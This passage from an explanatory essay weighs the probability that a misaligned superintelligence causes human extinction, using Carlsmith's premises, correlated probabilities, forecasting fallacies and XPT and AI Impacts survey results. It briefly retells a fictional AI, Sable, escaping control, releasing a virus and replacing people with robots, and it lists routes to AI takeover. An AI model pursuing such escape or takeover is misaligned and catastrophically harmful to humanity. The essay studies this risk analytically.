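The same multiplication works for our six premises. This table gives every premise the same conditional probability, which is unrealistic but shows how quickly the combined probability falls.

| Probability of each premise | Probability of all six |
|---|---|
| 99 percent | 94 percent |
| 95 percent | 74 percent |
| 90 percent | 53 percent |
| 80 percent | 26 percent |
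| 50 percent | 1.6 percent |

Someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not, given a misaligned superintelligence, needs to give the premises an average probability of about 89 percent, and being 95 percent sure requires more than 99 percent for each.

These totals are correct only if each premise's probability is estimated assuming the earlier premises are true. People often judge each premise on its own and multiply anyway, which treats the premises as independent. They aren't, since a system that can out-think humanity can probably also get money and machines.

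Suppose superiority and access each have an 80 percent chance of being true. If they were independent, the chance that both are true would be 64 percent. Now suppose access has a 95 percent chance if the system is superior and only a 20 percent chance if it isn't. Access still has an 80 percent chance overall, but the chance that both are true rises to 76 percent.

The effect is larger over more premises. Suppose the system is equally likely to be vastly stronger than humanity or only somewhat strong. If it is vastly stronger, each of the first five premises has a 98 percent chance of being true, and if it is only somewhat strong, each has a 62 percent chance. Each premise still has an 80 percent chance overall, but the chance that all five are true is about 50 percent, compared with 33 percent if they were independent.

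Correlation between the premises can also lower the combined probability. A system that has already won has less to fear from people, so it might be less likely to have a motive to kill them in the cases where the other five premises hold.

| Assumption | First five premises | All six |
|---|---|---|
| All independent, at 80 percent each | 33 percent | 26 percent |
| The first five depend on how strong the system is | 50 percent | 40 percent |
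| The same, but motive is only 65 percent likely if the first five hold | 50 percent | 32 percent |

If we know only that each of six premises is 80 percent likely on its own, the chance that all six are true could be anything from zero to 80 percent. That chance can't be higher than the probability of the least likely premise, however closely the premises are connected.

### Can a long list make anything look unlikely?

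Yudkowsky describes a common error, the "multiple stage fallacy", in which someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and concludes that the event is very unlikely. In August 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall, and Trump won.

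One surprise doesn't prove that 2 percent was wrong, but the method had a clear flaw. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably much stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50 percent. Similarly, an AI that has already taken over the armies and the banks is probably much more capable than it looked at the start, so its chance of succeeding at the next stage should be higher too.

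Carlsmith accepts that people may fail to imagine the earlier premises being true. He adds that they may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that every extra premise lowers the combined probability. Someone who never goes above 90 percent for a premise can give six premises a combined probability of at most 53 percent, and thirty premises at most about 4 percent. They could make extinction look very unlikely just by splitting self-sufficiency into electricity, cooling, mining, transport and so on.

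Carlsmith checked his estimate by rewriting the argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent. Their product was again about 5 percent. As he admits, this is weak support for his first estimate, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version.

Conversely, he also warns that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to go right. A vivid story can do this too. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, Sable has to escape, raise money, find helpers, release a virus without being stopped, keep the survivors cooperative, replace them with robots, and avoid losing to a rival AI. If each of the seven steps had a 90 percent chance of success, the whole plan would have a 48 percent chance.

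Adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group to estimate the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in US-Soviet relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although a break with or without an invasion must be at least as likely as a break with one.

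These two warnings apply to different mistakes, so they don't cancel out. Someone with a long list of steps should check that each probability assumes the earlier steps hold, and someone with a story should count the steps in it. The same argument could contain both mistakes if it leaves out half the steps and underestimates the probability of the rest.

### Several routes to the same end

Defenders of the argument can reply that Sable's plan doesn't have to be likely, because an AI could win in other ways. Bales and colleagues name three reasons AI systems might gain power: they could be far better than people at useful tasks ("supercapability"), they could exist in a huge number of copies ("supernumerosity"), or people could hand them power voluntarily. If each independently had a 20 percent chance of leading to a takeover, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent.

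This is a good reply to someone who treats the low probability of one story as the probability of takeover. Carlsmith similarly calls his own total a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. He would add a percentage point or two for this.

But whichever route to takeover the system uses, it still needs a way to kill everyone, machines to replace them and a reason to do it. If the chance of a motive were 50 percent for every route, the chance of extinction couldn't exceed 50 percent, however many routes there were. The routes also aren't independent, since good monitoring of AI systems, for instance, could block several of them at once.

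The reply is strongest for premises that a system could satisfy in many unrelated ways. Access is one example, since the system could steal money, earn it for an owner or persuade someone to provide it. The reply is weaker for the premise that a system could make advanced chips without people, because every method requires a lot of specialised machinery.

### What have forecasters been asked?

Researchers can ask people directly how likely extinction is, instead of multiplying the probabilities of the premises. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people who had forecast accurately in the past, mostly about politics and economics over the next year or two. Participants worked in teams, explained their reasoning and could win money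 for persuading others.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI risk?*, by the institute and Rose Hadshar, explains that the question was whether AI would cause human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000. This is slightly looser than our definition, since 4,000 survivors would count as extinction. A Metaculus question by lbiii (2024) uses the same threshold.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports forecasts of an "existential catastrophe" by 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. The institute brought the two groups together in April and May 2023. The term meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover, so a comfortable life under the permanent control of machines wouldn't count.

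AI Impacts asks a much broader question in its surveys of AI researchers. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, it asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

The Forecasting Research Institute's most recent forecasts, from May and June 2026, are about mass death rather than extinction. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

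| Who made the forecast | Outcome caused by AI | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.38 percent |
| 29 AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 3 percent |
| 11 sceptics, 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 | 0.12 percent |
| 11 worried experts, 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 | 20 percent |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5 percent, or 10 percent on one version |
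| Metaculus users, 2025 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 2 percent |
| Experts, 2026, if AI advances slowly | More than a tenth of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2 percent |
| Experts, 2026, if AI advances rapidly | More than a tenth of people die within five years, by 2100 | 10 percent |

### What the wording changes

The AI Impacts question combines extinction and disempowerment. An answer of 10 percent could mean a 1 percent chance of extinction and a 9 percent chance that people survive without power, or the reverse. People who quote the 5 percent median as the chance that AI will kill everyone are therefore claiming more than the researchers said.

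AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that the survey asked about such outcomes in four ways and got similar answers. The version with a median of 10 percent asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. That is only one way AI could cause those outcomes, yet the question got a higher median than the one about AI in general. Different people answered the two questions, as in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, and naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

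AI Impacts also reports that 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey, so the result doesn't come from optimists giving up halfway. But researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to start the survey, which could also bias the result.

The XPT asked about both mass death and extinction. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and the median AI expert gave 12 percent. The median extinction estimates were about 18 percent as large for superforecasters and 25 percent as large for experts. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that both groups thought most AI catastrophes would leave survivors. If the experts' 25 percent ratio still applied, the 10 percent in the 2026 forecast for rapid progress would correspond to about a 2.5 percent chance of extinction.

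Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on the format of the question. A reader's comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes a description of a public survey in which asking for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to such numbers, but nobody had tested this.

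### Whose forecasts deserve more trust?

The XPT ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures predate most of the recent progress in AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall, which doesn't settle which group to believe. A good record over three years is also limited evidence about the year 2100.

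The tournament also rewarded people for predicting each other's long-range forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction from AI. The median was 0.088 percent for the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 percent for the top fifth of AI experts, though the latter group had only five people. Superforecasters may have done well because many of them know each other, and nobody knows whether skill at predicting other people's forecasts helps with forecasting the distant future.

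Months of argument changed few participants' minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially about dates too distant for anyone to prove them wrong. It also found that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were.

### Why do sceptics and worried experts disagree?

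The 2023 study is the most useful here because both groups expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried expert gave 88 percent. Their disagreement was therefore mostly about what would happen after that.

The Forecasting Research Institute traces the groups' disagreement partly to whether killing every living person would remain difficult for an advanced AI, which is our lethality premise. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, and how well society would respond. Some sceptics expected a "long tail" of tasks that would still require people, which is a reason to doubt the self-sufficiency premise.

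Much of the gap was about timing. The median worried expert expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried experts 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. So the sceptics' 0.12 percent is weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, since they doubted that AI would be running the world by 2100.

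The worried experts also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. One commenter on the study objected that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so an argument that fails to persuade skilled forecasters probably isn't good enough. Another commenter quoted the worried group's summary, which began by saying that "non-extinction requires many things to go right". On that view, survival, rather than extinction, depends on a long chain of successes.

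Both sides can describe the same numbers this way. Carlsmith restated his six premises as six ways for people to avoid catastrophe, any one of which would be enough. For example, he gave a 60 percent probability that misaligned power-seeking won't grow to the point of disempowering everyone. The restatement doesn't change the combined probability, but it can help a reader notice a number that seemed reasonable only because of the premise's wording.

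### Forecasts that don't assume superintelligence

Most of these forecasts include the chance that nobody builds a misaligned superintelligence, so they aren't direct answers to our question. If we ignore other ways AI could cause extinction, the AI experts' 3 percent could come from a 10 percent chance that a misaligned superintelligence is built by 2100 and a 30 percent chance that, if built, it causes extinction by then. It could also come from a 60 percent chance of the first and a 5 percent chance of the second. A person with a low forecast could therefore think such a system would be very deadly but not expect anyone to build one.

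A survey after the XPT came closer, because participants had to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the economy as much, would arrive by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median forecast of human extinction was 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200, and the AI experts' was 6 percent by 2100 and 7 percent by 2200. Without it, the same superforecasters and experts had put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 and 2 percent. But the follow-up question covered extinction from any cause, and participants didn't have to assume that the AI was misaligned.
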